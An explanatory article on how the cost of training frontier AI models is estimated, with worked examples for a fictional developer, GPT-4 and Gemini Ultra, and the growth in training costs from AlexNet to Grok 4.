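# The cost of training frontier AI models

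## What a training run is and what its cost includes

A frontier AI model is one that is among the world's most capable when released, or among those trained with the most computation. The two groups largely overlap. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models by running tens of thousands of specialized chips, or more, for weeks or months. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run rose about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. They counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive models when released.

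The cost of training a model affects which companies can stay at the frontier, and some laws use it as a threshold for regulation. Two figures for the same model can differ tenfold or even a hundredfold without either being wrong, because the people quoting them count different things.

### How a developer makes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little. Adjusting a few billion of them is cheap by the standards of the industry, so researchers first use small models to try out ideas, such as a different mix of text or a change in the model's internal design. Larger test runs, which developers call derisking runs, check whether the plan will work at full scale. Much of this work fails, but it still uses chip time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, complains in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025)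 that published research shows only what worked and leaves out the late-night debugging and the sudden jumps in error.

The next stage, pre-training, runs trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it continues text rather than answering questions.

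Post-training turns this raw model into a usable product. It typically starts with training on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes post-training as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

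Post-training used to be a small part of the budget. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of all training computation, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have changed that because they must generate a long text for every practice attempt. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) measured the energy used to train Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that post-training the reasoning versions took 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary ones.

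The final training run is the computation that produces the model a developer releases. It consists of pre-training and post-training. Running a trained model is called inference. This happens when people use the released model, and also inside the laboratory, for example when one model generates synthetic data (artificial text) to train another.

Olmo 3 is far smaller than a frontier model, but its developers published an unusually full log of its training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with roughly 47 days for pre-training and nine for post-training. It puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

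Even here, what counts as the "final run" is slightly unclear. The nine days include repeated attempts at each post-training stage with different settings. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, on 224 chips, to make an improved version. Neither period includes the search for a working recipe. For an earlier project, Tülu 3, that search took on the order of thousands of small experiments and evaluations, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

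### FLOP, chip-hours and utilization

The computation in a training run is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six FLOP per parameter per token. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies it to EvoLM, a small research model with 4 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens of training text, for a total of about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

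How long that takes depends on the chip. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Real training runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of the peak they achieve is called utilization, often written MFU. At 40%, the figure used as typical in the EvoLM calculation, one A100 performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. EvoLM therefore needs about 17,000 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. At $1.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $26,000. In principle, the cost is the same whether 17 chips run for 1,000 hours or 1,000 chips run for 17 hours.

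Frontier runs are thousands of times larger. The H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization would take around 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. At 20% utilization, both figures would double. Outsiders seldom know the true utilization, so their cost estimates depend on the value they assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training, and less for reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating answers.

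Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Three A100s together have roughly the peak speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. This estimate covers research, training and serving users, and does not show how much of the capacity went into any one model.

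### From the electricity bill to the price of the cluster

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkspur owns a cluster of 200,000 H100s. It paid $25,000 per chip, including servers and networking. The final training run of its new model used the whole cluster for 2,500 hours, or about three and a half months, for a total of 500 million chip-hours. Each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, drew one kilowatt, and electricity cost ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

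| What the figure counts | How it adds up | "Cost of the model" |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the final run | 500 million kilowatt-hours at $0.10 | $50 million |
| Amortized hardware plus energy | $450 million of lost hardware value, plus electricity | $500 million |
| Cloud-price cost of the final run | 500 million chip-hours at $2 | $1 billion |
| All development compute, at rental prices | final run, plus $4 billion of other research computing | $5 billion |
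| Development compute, staff and data | $2 billion more | $7 billion |
| Larkspur's whole spending over the period | $4 billion more for serving users, $1 billion for everything else | $12 billion |
| Purchase price of the cluster | 200,000 chips at $25,000 | $5 billion |

So Larkspur's model cost $50 million, or $500 million, or $5 billion, and a press officer could defend any of the three.

The narrowest count includes only electricity, which is a small part of the expense. Across the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues examined, energy averaged 9% of the combined hardware and energy cost of the final run. People who count electricity usually care about its environmental impact, and they also have to decide which stages to include. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) separates the electricity for early experiments, the main run and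 inference. Morrison's total for the development of Olmo 3 was about 12.3 million kilowatt-hours. At Larkspur's rate, that electricity would cost $1.2 million, even though the models are far from the frontier.

Amortized cost is the value that the hardware loses during the run. Larkspur still has its chips when the run ends, but they are worth less, mostly because newer ones have come out. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year. On that assumption, Larkspur's cluster loses roughly 9% of its value during the run, which is where the $450 million comes from. Amortized cost is probably the best measure of the resources the run itself consumed, at least for a developer that owns its machines.

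The cloud-price cost is the price of renting the same chips for the same hours. Cottier and colleagues estimated it at about twice the amortized cost on average, partly because public rental prices overstate the costs of developers who own their hardware or have negotiated private deals. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing, so a rental price is the right kind of measure for them, even if they don't pay the advertised rate.

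Development compute is all the computing that goes into making models, including experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and models that were never released. Larkspur's final run makes up a fifth of it, which is a realistic share. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took between about 10% and 23% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, over periods of roughly a year in 2024 and 2025. They also point out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader could get a similar model for a fraction of the original cost. For such a competitor, the $1 billion figure is a better guide than the $5 billion one.

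Development compute is hard to assign to a single model, and the problem gets worse with every wider measure of cost. An experiment may inform three later models, or none. Charging all of it to the one model Larkspur released is an accounting choice, and a company that released four models in the year could reasonably divide the same bill by four.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including shares in the company, made up 29–49% of the total development cost of four models released between 2020 and 2023. Even their broadest cost figure excludes data acquisition and data center buildings.

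A developer's total spending also includes inference for users, sales, offices and other expenses. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on development compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Investors need a total like this to judge whether the business can cover its costs, but it is a misleading measure of what a model costs because a large part of it depends on how many people use the product.

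The cluster's $5 billion purchase price is not directly comparable to the other rows, because it bought an asset that will go on to train the next model or serve customers. The other rows count things that Larkspur used up, or would have used up had it rented. The purchase price still matters because a newcomer who wants to own such a cluster has to raise the money before training anything. Larkspur's development compute also comes to $5 billion, which is a coincidence of round numbers, and a reader who sees "$5 billion" in a headline cannot tell which of the two the journalist meant.

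### Why real figures are scarce

Real developers publish few of the inputs that a table like Larkspur's requires. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in December 2026 that disclosing how much computation its models take puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. The Chinese technology site IT之家, which reported the remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), added that the large laboratories generally keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons.

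Outsiders therefore estimate the cost from what they can observe, such as how many chips a developer has, how long a run lasted, and what a chip-hour rents for. Because these figures are multiplied together, their uncertainties compound. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a data center in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The three low values give a cloud-price cost of about $130 million, and the three high values give $1.2 billion. All three are unlikely to be off in the same direction, so the plausible range is narrower, but still wide.

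Leaked documents can help in estimating company totals. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending ultimately come from documents that investors received in September of that year and journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI could not fully determine what the line item "research compute amortization" in those documents means.

Outside estimates can also be biased in one direction. McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated the computation behind Anthropic's Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A cost estimate based on too high a FLOP figure would overstate the cost of the final run proportionally, even if it used the right chip price and utilization.

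AI companies have started to disclose better data. Anthropic now publishes some information on how it divides its computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Stock market listings have been more useful, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its finances. MiniMax and Z.ai both reported their research computing bills when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. But those filings gave only totals, so to find out what share went to final runs, Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of each released model from its FLOP count, an assumed utilization and an assumed price per chip-hour.

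## GPT-4 and three ways to price a training run

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing the model's size, training hardware or cost. The details that leaked within months are specific enough to follow an estimate from start to finish. Cottier and colleagues priced GPT-4 in three ways: the amortized cost of the final training run, the cost of that run at cloud prices, and the full development cost, including staff. They applied the first two methods to dozens of models but the third to only four, because it took longer and required a list of the people who had worked on each model.

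### From FLOP to chip-hours

Most outside estimates of a final run come down to one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The term in brackets is the number of FLOP one chip performs in an hour. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An A100 with a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 34% utilization performs about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so the run needed roughly 55 million chip-hours.

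These inputs trace back to *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that drew on many unnamed sources. According to a summary by the investment site LongPort (2023), about 25,000 A100s ran for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization, for a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 34% figure is the midpoint of that utilization range.

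That utilization is believable. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* put the ceiling for A100s at about 60%. LongPort attributed GPT-4's low utilization partly to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from an earlier saved copy, and partly to the work of combining results from so many chips.

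The figure of 55 million chip-hours mostly restates the inputs to Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI calculated GPT-4's FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run, so dividing the FLOP by the speed of the chips gives roughly the original chip-hours (25,000 chips running for 95 days make 57 million). An error in the assumed utilization therefore cancels out, but an error in the number of chips or days changes the cost estimate. For a model whose developer publishes its parameters and training tokens, the FLOP count is reliable, but a wrong guess about utilization distorts the cost estimate.

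The leaked numbers have little independent support. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* describes a cluster of about 25,000 A100s that Microsoft built in Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, but the original leak came from the same firm. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" database entry, a label for values that could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction.

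### The value the hardware lost

Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortized approach, which starts with the price of a chip. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. It sits in a server with seven others, along with ordinary processors, memory and the links between the chips. They compared the price of Nvidia's complete server with that of eight loose chips and found that the server raises the cost per chip by 66%. The network that connects the servers makes up about 19% of the cost of a cluster, which adds 23% to the price of the servers. A $15,000 chip therefore costs about $30,600 once installed, and 25,000 of them cost about $765 million. Their own estimate of the acquisition cost of GPT-4's hardware is $800 million.

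Next, Cottier and colleagues depreciate the hardware. They assume it keeps 72% of its value after a year, because AI chips have delivered about 38% more computing per dollar each year (0.14 orders of magnitude). They count depreciation from 90 days after a chip goes on the market, to allow for delivery. For the A100, that date was August 2020, about 21 months before the GPT-4 run. When the run began, an installed chip was worth about 57% of its original cost, or $17,400.

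The share of this value that belongs to the run is:

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, so 55 million chip-hours are about 6,280 chip-years. The 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss, which is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. The result is $35 million.

This is a linear approximation. An exact calculation would use an exponential curve and require the number of chips and the length of the run separately, but outsiders can often estimate only their product. The error is small even for a year-long run, where the approximation gives a loss of 32% instead of 28%.

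Cottier and colleagues also add the cost of electricity. They multiply the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it draws in practice (75% for Nvidia chips), an overhead for cooling and power distribution (10% at companies like Microsoft), and the price of electricity. If an A100 and its share of the server have a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts, GPT-4's run used about 36 million kilowatt-hours. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that would have cost $3 million. This brings the total to $38 million, close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

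AI chips make up 44% of the hardware and energy cost, averaged over the frontier models in the study. The rest of the server, including the manufacturer's markup, accounts for 29%, the network between servers for 17%, and energy for the remainder. The split between chip and server is approximate because it relies on price comparisons for just three generations of Nvidia chip.

The weakest step in the GPT-4 estimate is probably the depreciation before the run. The formula implies that an A100 lost almost half its value in two years, but in the price data that Cottier and colleagues collected, it sold for $12,500 in 2022, only 17% less than in 2020. Using that price, and keeping the same yearly depreciation rate for the run itself, raises the hardware cost from $35 million to about $52 million.

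### The rental price

The cloud-price approach replaces all these steps with a single rental price. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, used it to estimate GPT-4's training cost at $78 million, adjusted for inflation. Cottier and Rahman led the work on both this figure and the $40 million one, so the two are not independent. They cover the same training run and differ only in how they price it.

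A total of $78 million for 55 million chip-hours is about $1.42 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis had surveyed startups and larger companies in the months before GPT-4's release, and reported a baseline of about $1.50 for large A100 clusters, with better deals for some customers. LongPort's summary of the leak assumed $1 per hour and gave a total of $63 million.

Cottier and colleagues looked for the price that the developer's most likely cloud provider, which for OpenAI was Microsoft, charged closest to when the developer would have ordered the chips. They used the rate for a three-year commitment, even though few training runs last more than a few months. Providers often quoted them prices well below the public list, and the three-year rate was the closest to those quotes.

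Even at such discounts, rental prices overstate an owner's costs because they include the provider's profit and cover the hours when the machines go unrented. Microsoft owned the machines OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The run used up perhaps $40 million worth of Microsoft's hardware and electricity, while OpenAI paid an amount set by its private agreement with Microsoft.

However, rent also covers things that the amortized approach leaves out, such as the building, its maintenance staff and interest on the money tied up in the cluster. By the formula above, the hardware was worth about $435 million at the start of the run, and borrowing that sum for 95 days at 8% a year costs $9 million. The true cost to an owner therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

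Each figure applies only to the chips and prices of its time. On H100s at the same utilization, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 17 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI treats as the general market rate for an H100, the run would cost $35 million. Data centers have grown even faster than chips have improved. Lee (2025) reports in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month by December 2025.

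### Adding experiments and staff

The third approach covers development from the first experiments to publication. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing went into GPT-4 before the final run, so Cottier and colleagues looked at models with better records. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14% to the computation of the largest one, not counting failures and other experiments. The team behind OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, put the total cost at roughly twice that of its largest run. Smaller models took about 63% of the computation for BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. From these cases and a study of Meta's infrastructure, Cottier and colleagues estimated that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, with a median of 2.2.

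Applied to GPT-4, this gives about $90 million for hardware over the whole of development, compared with $4 million for GPT-3.

Pay was harder to estimate. GPT-4's technical report lists 284 contributors, but not how much time each spent on the model. Cottier and colleagues assumed between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. They took salaries and shares from two websites that collect pay data, and estimated a median of $330,000 per person per year, including taxes and benefits. Most of the uncertainty comes from the shares, which they valued at between $35,000 and $490,000 a year.

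The ranges below cover the four models they studied this way: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

| Part of the development cost | Including equity | Excluding equity |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues suspect it is too high. Google's paper names 941 contributors, and the researchers think they may have overestimated the labor even though they counted 428 of these people at only about 1% of a full-time job each. Google's chips also cost it relatively little, so staff costs make up a larger share of the total.

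OpenAI's accounts for 2022 suggest a smaller share for staff. TweakTown, repeating figures from *Fortune*, lists $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other expenses. Staff would then be 16% of the total, below even the range without equity. But these figures cover the whole company, including some computing used to serve users.

### Why the figures for GPT-4 differ

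If hardware made up 47% to 64% of GPT-4's development cost, $90 million of hardware implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million. That fits the only figure from OpenAI itself. Meyer (2024) writes in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that chief executive Sam Altman "vaguely pegged" the training cost at "more than" $100 million.

Altman did not say what this included. The final run alone would have cost more than $100 million only if OpenAI paid more than about $1.80 per chip-hour. That rate is above the market baseline and seems unlikely for a customer with such close ties to its provider. Altman more likely meant a broader cost that included at least some experiments or staff.

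*Report on Frontier Model Training* works from the company's total spending to a much higher estimate for GPT-4, half a billion dollars. It does so mainly because leaks showed that OpenAI spent over $400 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained the model. But OpenAI also developed other models and ran public products that year, which weakens the argument.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Basis |
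|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | Estimate by Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run, at $1 per chip-hour | $63 million | Estimate in LongPort |
| Final run, cloud-price cost | $78 million | Estimate by Stanford HAI |
| Unspecified | "more than" $100 million | Statement by Altman |
| All development, amortized hardware only | $90 million | Estimate by Cottier and colleagues |
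| All development, with energy and staff | $140–190 million | Implied by the shares above |
| Top-down, from company spending | $500 million | Estimate in *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million | Estimate by Cottier and colleagues |

The gap between $40 million and $800 million is the easiest to explain. Under the depreciation formula, a cluster that cost $765 million lost about $330 million of its value before the run began and $35 million during it, and was still worth $400 million afterwards. Only the $35 million counts toward GPT-4. The purchase price is at least the right order of magnitude. According to TechCentral, Microsoft's cloud chief Scott Guthrie told reporters that the cost of the OpenAI supercomputer was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars.

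The top-down figure is more plausible than it first appears. A final run at $78 million would be 19% of the $416 million that OpenAI spent on computing and data in 2022, within the 10–23% that Denain and Wu estimated for later final runs. But that range corresponds to total computing of roughly four to ten times the final run, while Cottier and colleagues assumed 1.2 to 4 times, based on older and mostly smaller projects. If OpenAI was already experimenting on the later scale in 2022, Cottier and colleagues' figure of $90 million for development hardware is too low, perhaps by half or more.

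### How large the errors are

Cottier and colleagues simulated the combined uncertainty of their inputs. For models trained on Nvidia chips, they expect the true amortized cost to be between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate 90% of the time. For GPT-4, that range is $12 million to $160 million. The estimate of acquisition cost depends on fewer unknowns and is usually within a factor of two of the true cost.

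Most of this uncertainty comes from the number of chip-hours, which could be off by a factor of three, and the price of a chip, which could be off by a factor of two. The estimate of GPT-4's chip-hours may be less accurate than average because it comes from a leak. Epoch AI's "speculative" label allows for a true cost 31 times the $40 million estimate, but that is implausible because it would be over $1.2 billion, more than twice what OpenAI spent on everything in 2022.

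The depreciation rate has little effect on the estimates. Cottier and colleagues tried a slower rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, which lowered the estimates by 15% on average, and a faster one of 0.18, which raised them by 10%. The effect is small because when hardware loses value faster, a run uses up a larger share of the remaining value, but less value remains when the run starts. Shifting the assumed purchase and starting dates by a month or more changed the results by 10% at most.

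They could compare their estimates with reported costs for only two models:

- OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost about $2,500 an hour, according to Meta's training log, or $1.98 million in total. The cloud-price approach gave $1.5 million and the amortized approach $700,000.
- BLOOM's developers had a grant of €3 million for the whole project, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. A proportional share of the grant is about $1.2 million. The cloud-price approach gave $2 million and the amortized approach $0.8–0.9 million.

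The cloud price came closer for OPT, and the amortized cost came closer for BLOOM. None of the four estimates is wildly wrong, but this is an easy test. The developers of both models had published how much hardware they used and for how long, so the comparison mostly checks the price of a chip-hour. It is weak evidence about the accuracy of estimates for GPT-4, whose chip-hours are uncertain.

The ranges also exclude some costs entirely, including training data and some failed runs. The two estimates of the final run include restarts after a crash, since the chips were running during the repeated work, but they exclude runs that OpenAI abandoned. The third approach includes abandoned runs only through the rough multiplier for experiments. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning separately from the main training computation, so the figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP leaves out most of GPT-4's post-training,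 which was probably a small omission in 2022.

### Gemini Ultra and the price of a TPU

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its competitor to GPT-4, on TPUs, chips it designed itself. It rents some TPUs to cloud customers but has never sold any, so they have no purchase price.

Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high estimate of what a TPU costs Google. For the low estimate, they took the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100 and adjusted it for the TPU's performance and age. This leaves out the cost of designing the chip and ignores that Google makes fewer chips than Nvidia. For the high estimate, they estimated what an equally fast Nvidia chip would have sold for, which includes Nvidia's markup. For the fourth generation of TPU, the low estimate was $2,203 and the high estimate was $12,119. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200.

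On that basis, Gemini Ultra's final run cost $30 million. The estimate falls to roughly $13 million with the low chip price and rises to about $70 million with the high one. Stanford HAI's cloud-price estimate for the same run is $191 million, more than six times the amortized figure. For GPT-4, the ratio is about two.

Gemini Ultra cost more than GPT-4 at rental prices but less by amortized cost. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over twice as much as GPT-4. At rental prices, the two models cost almost the same per 10²⁴ FLOP, $3.7 million for GPT-4 and $3.8 million for Gemini Ultra, so the larger run cost more. By amortized cost, Google paid $0.6 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with $1.9 million for GPT-4, a difference large enough to outweigh the size of the run. Some of that difference is a real advantage of making one's own chips, but the estimate of how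 much depends on a TPU price that could be wrong by a factor of four.

### Reinforcement learning and missing inputs

A single utilization figure was good enough for GPT-4, whose training was nearly all pre-training. It works less well for reasoning models, because chips are less busy when generating the long answers that reinforcement learning requires. Patel and Wong explain that the chips have to reload the model's parameters from memory for every new token, which leaves the arithmetic units idle in the meantime. They calculated that eight H100s generating 20 tokens a second from a trillion-parameter model would have a utilization below 5%.

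That example concerns a chatbot answering one user. In reinforcement learning, a developer can generate many answers at once, so each load from memory serves all of them. This should raise utilization, though chips may still sit idle while the longest answers finish or a grader scores the results.

At $1.42 per A100-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP cost $3.7 million at 34% utilization and $15 million at a quarter of that utilization. If reinforcement learning makes up a fifth of a model's FLOP and runs at a quarter of the utilization of pre-training, it accounts for half of the cost. An outsider who applied the pre-training utilization to the whole run would underestimate the cost by almost 40%.

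The size of a training run has a similar but weaker effect. In an Epoch AI simulator described by The Decoder, utilization falls as training runs grow, and it falls sooner on older chips. Applying a small run's utilization figure to a large run therefore underestimates the large run's cost.

For newer models, outsiders often lack the inputs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the parameter count, dataset size or training duration of several of their largest recent models. Epoch AI sometimes uses the formula in reverse, to estimate compute from cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and from this Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cost estimate based on that FLOP count would therefore just reproduce Anthropic's own statement.

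In other cases Epoch AI infers the computation from a model's scores on standard tests, using models with known computation as a guide. When it tested this method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they reason before answering. It lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 among the models above 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no figure for either.

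## The growth in cost from AlexNet to 2026

AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose win in a 2012 contest began the modern boom in neural networks, trained on two Nvidia gaming cards for five to six days. The cards sold for about $500 each. If their price is spread over two years of use, the final training run cost roughly $8. Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost an estimated $490 million to train, about 60 million times as much.

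Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) was Ben Cottier's first attempt to measure how fast training costs grow. It counts only the cost of the chips, assumes they last two years and run at 35% utilization, and takes the price of computing from a trend across 470 graphics chips. The most expensive system it covers is Minerva, a Google mathematics model from June 2022, which it estimates cost $3.27 million to train.

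Scaling down from Minerva gives a cost of about $1.5 million for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go using roughly 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This figure assumes ordinary graphics chips, although DeepMind did much of the computation on Google's TPUs. It is probably too low, since Cottier's estimates were about twice as high on average when he used the prices of the chips that developers actually trained on.

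Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development at $4 million. Dividing that by 2.2, their median ratio of total computing to computing for the final run, gives a little under $2 million for the final run.

| Model | Date | Estimated cost of the final run | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | $8 | Two graphics cards over a two-year life |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | $1.5 million | Chips only, over a two-year life |
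| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | $2 million | Amortized hardware |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | Amortized hardware and energy |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | Amortized hardware and energy, or cloud price |

Training costs grew very unevenly. They rose about elevenfold a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, hardly at all between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, and about threefold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The cost measure changes across these estimates, which makes the comparison somewhat less exact, but the effect is far too small to explain the differences in growth.

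Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways. The first multiplied an estimated 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. The second added the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, but their agreement provides limited support for the figure because both use the same estimate of H100-hours. Epoch AI inferred that estimate from xAI's often vague public statements about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much larger Grok 4's training was.

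The chip-hours are also somewhat hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same run. Together they imply that the H100s ran at 57% of their usual peak speed, when 30–50% is typical. At 40%, the run would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost $700 million at $2 an hour. The two figures would be consistent if xAI did part of the training with less precise arithmetic, which H100s can do at twice the speed.

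### Why the fitted growth rates differ

Researchers measure the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's cost against its release date and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the factor by which costs multiply each year, and it depends heavily on which models they include.

| Series | Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2023), all notable systems | 124 | 2009–2022 | 3.1× (2.3–3.6) |
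| Epoch AI (2023), large-scale systems | 25 | 2015–2022 | 1.6× (1.3–2.5) |
| Cottier and colleagues, amortized cost | 41 | 2015–2023 | 2.4× (2.0–2.9) |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 2015–2023 | 3.0× (2.4–3.7) |
| Cottier and colleagues, cloud-price cost | 36 | 2015–2023 | 2.5× (2.1–3.1) |
| Cottier and colleagues, acquisition cost | 40 | 2015–2023 | 2.5× (2.1–3.0) |

The 124 systems in the 2023 study include many important but small ones. The fitted line rises from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022, far below the record cost in either year. The growth rate of 3.1× a year therefore mostly reflects how quickly ordinary researchers moved from desktop machines to clusters.

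The large-scale series, by contrast, makes growth look too slow. It consists of systems that used unusually large amounts of computation for their time, and two early ones, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were so expensive that they flatten the trend line. The selection method also contributes. When Cottier and colleagues later tried choosing models by their distance from the general compute trend, they found that this left out many earlier frontier models and made growth look slower. Choosing models that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when released avoids this, and using the top 3, 5 or 20 gave similar growth rates.

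The slow rate has also proved too low. Extended forward, the large-scale trend line reaches only $80 million at the start of 2030, and Grok 4 cost about six times that in 2025. Cottier also made an adjusted best guess in the same study, which was close to Grok 4's cost. It put the most expensive run of 2025 at $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion.

The number of models in the 2024 study varies between versions. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the original paper, mentions up to 45 frontier models and cost growth of two to three times a year. The latest version of the paper uses 41 models for its main result.

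Excluding models trained on TPUs makes a larger difference, raising growth from 2.4× to 3.0× a year. The line also fits better, accounting for 77% of the variation in log cost instead of 58%. The assumed chip prices are probably part of the reason. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of every TPU generation at about $5,000, while the Nvidia chips in their data went from $5,699 for a P100 in 2016 to $15,000 for an A100 in 2020. If Google's chips did stay that cheap, excluding them overstates growth for the industry as a whole. If the TPU estimates are wrong, including them adds noise and perhaps a downward bias. The sample without TPUs also has only 22 models, almost none of them from Google.

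The title of a later Epoch AI analysis, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), implies growth of 2.8× a year. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 2.4× a year under the same heading, which means costs double every nine and a half months. The eight-month figure matches the series that excludes TPUs, so the page may combine figures from two versions of the analysis. Over five years, costs would grow 80-fold at the slower rate and 180-fold at the faster one.

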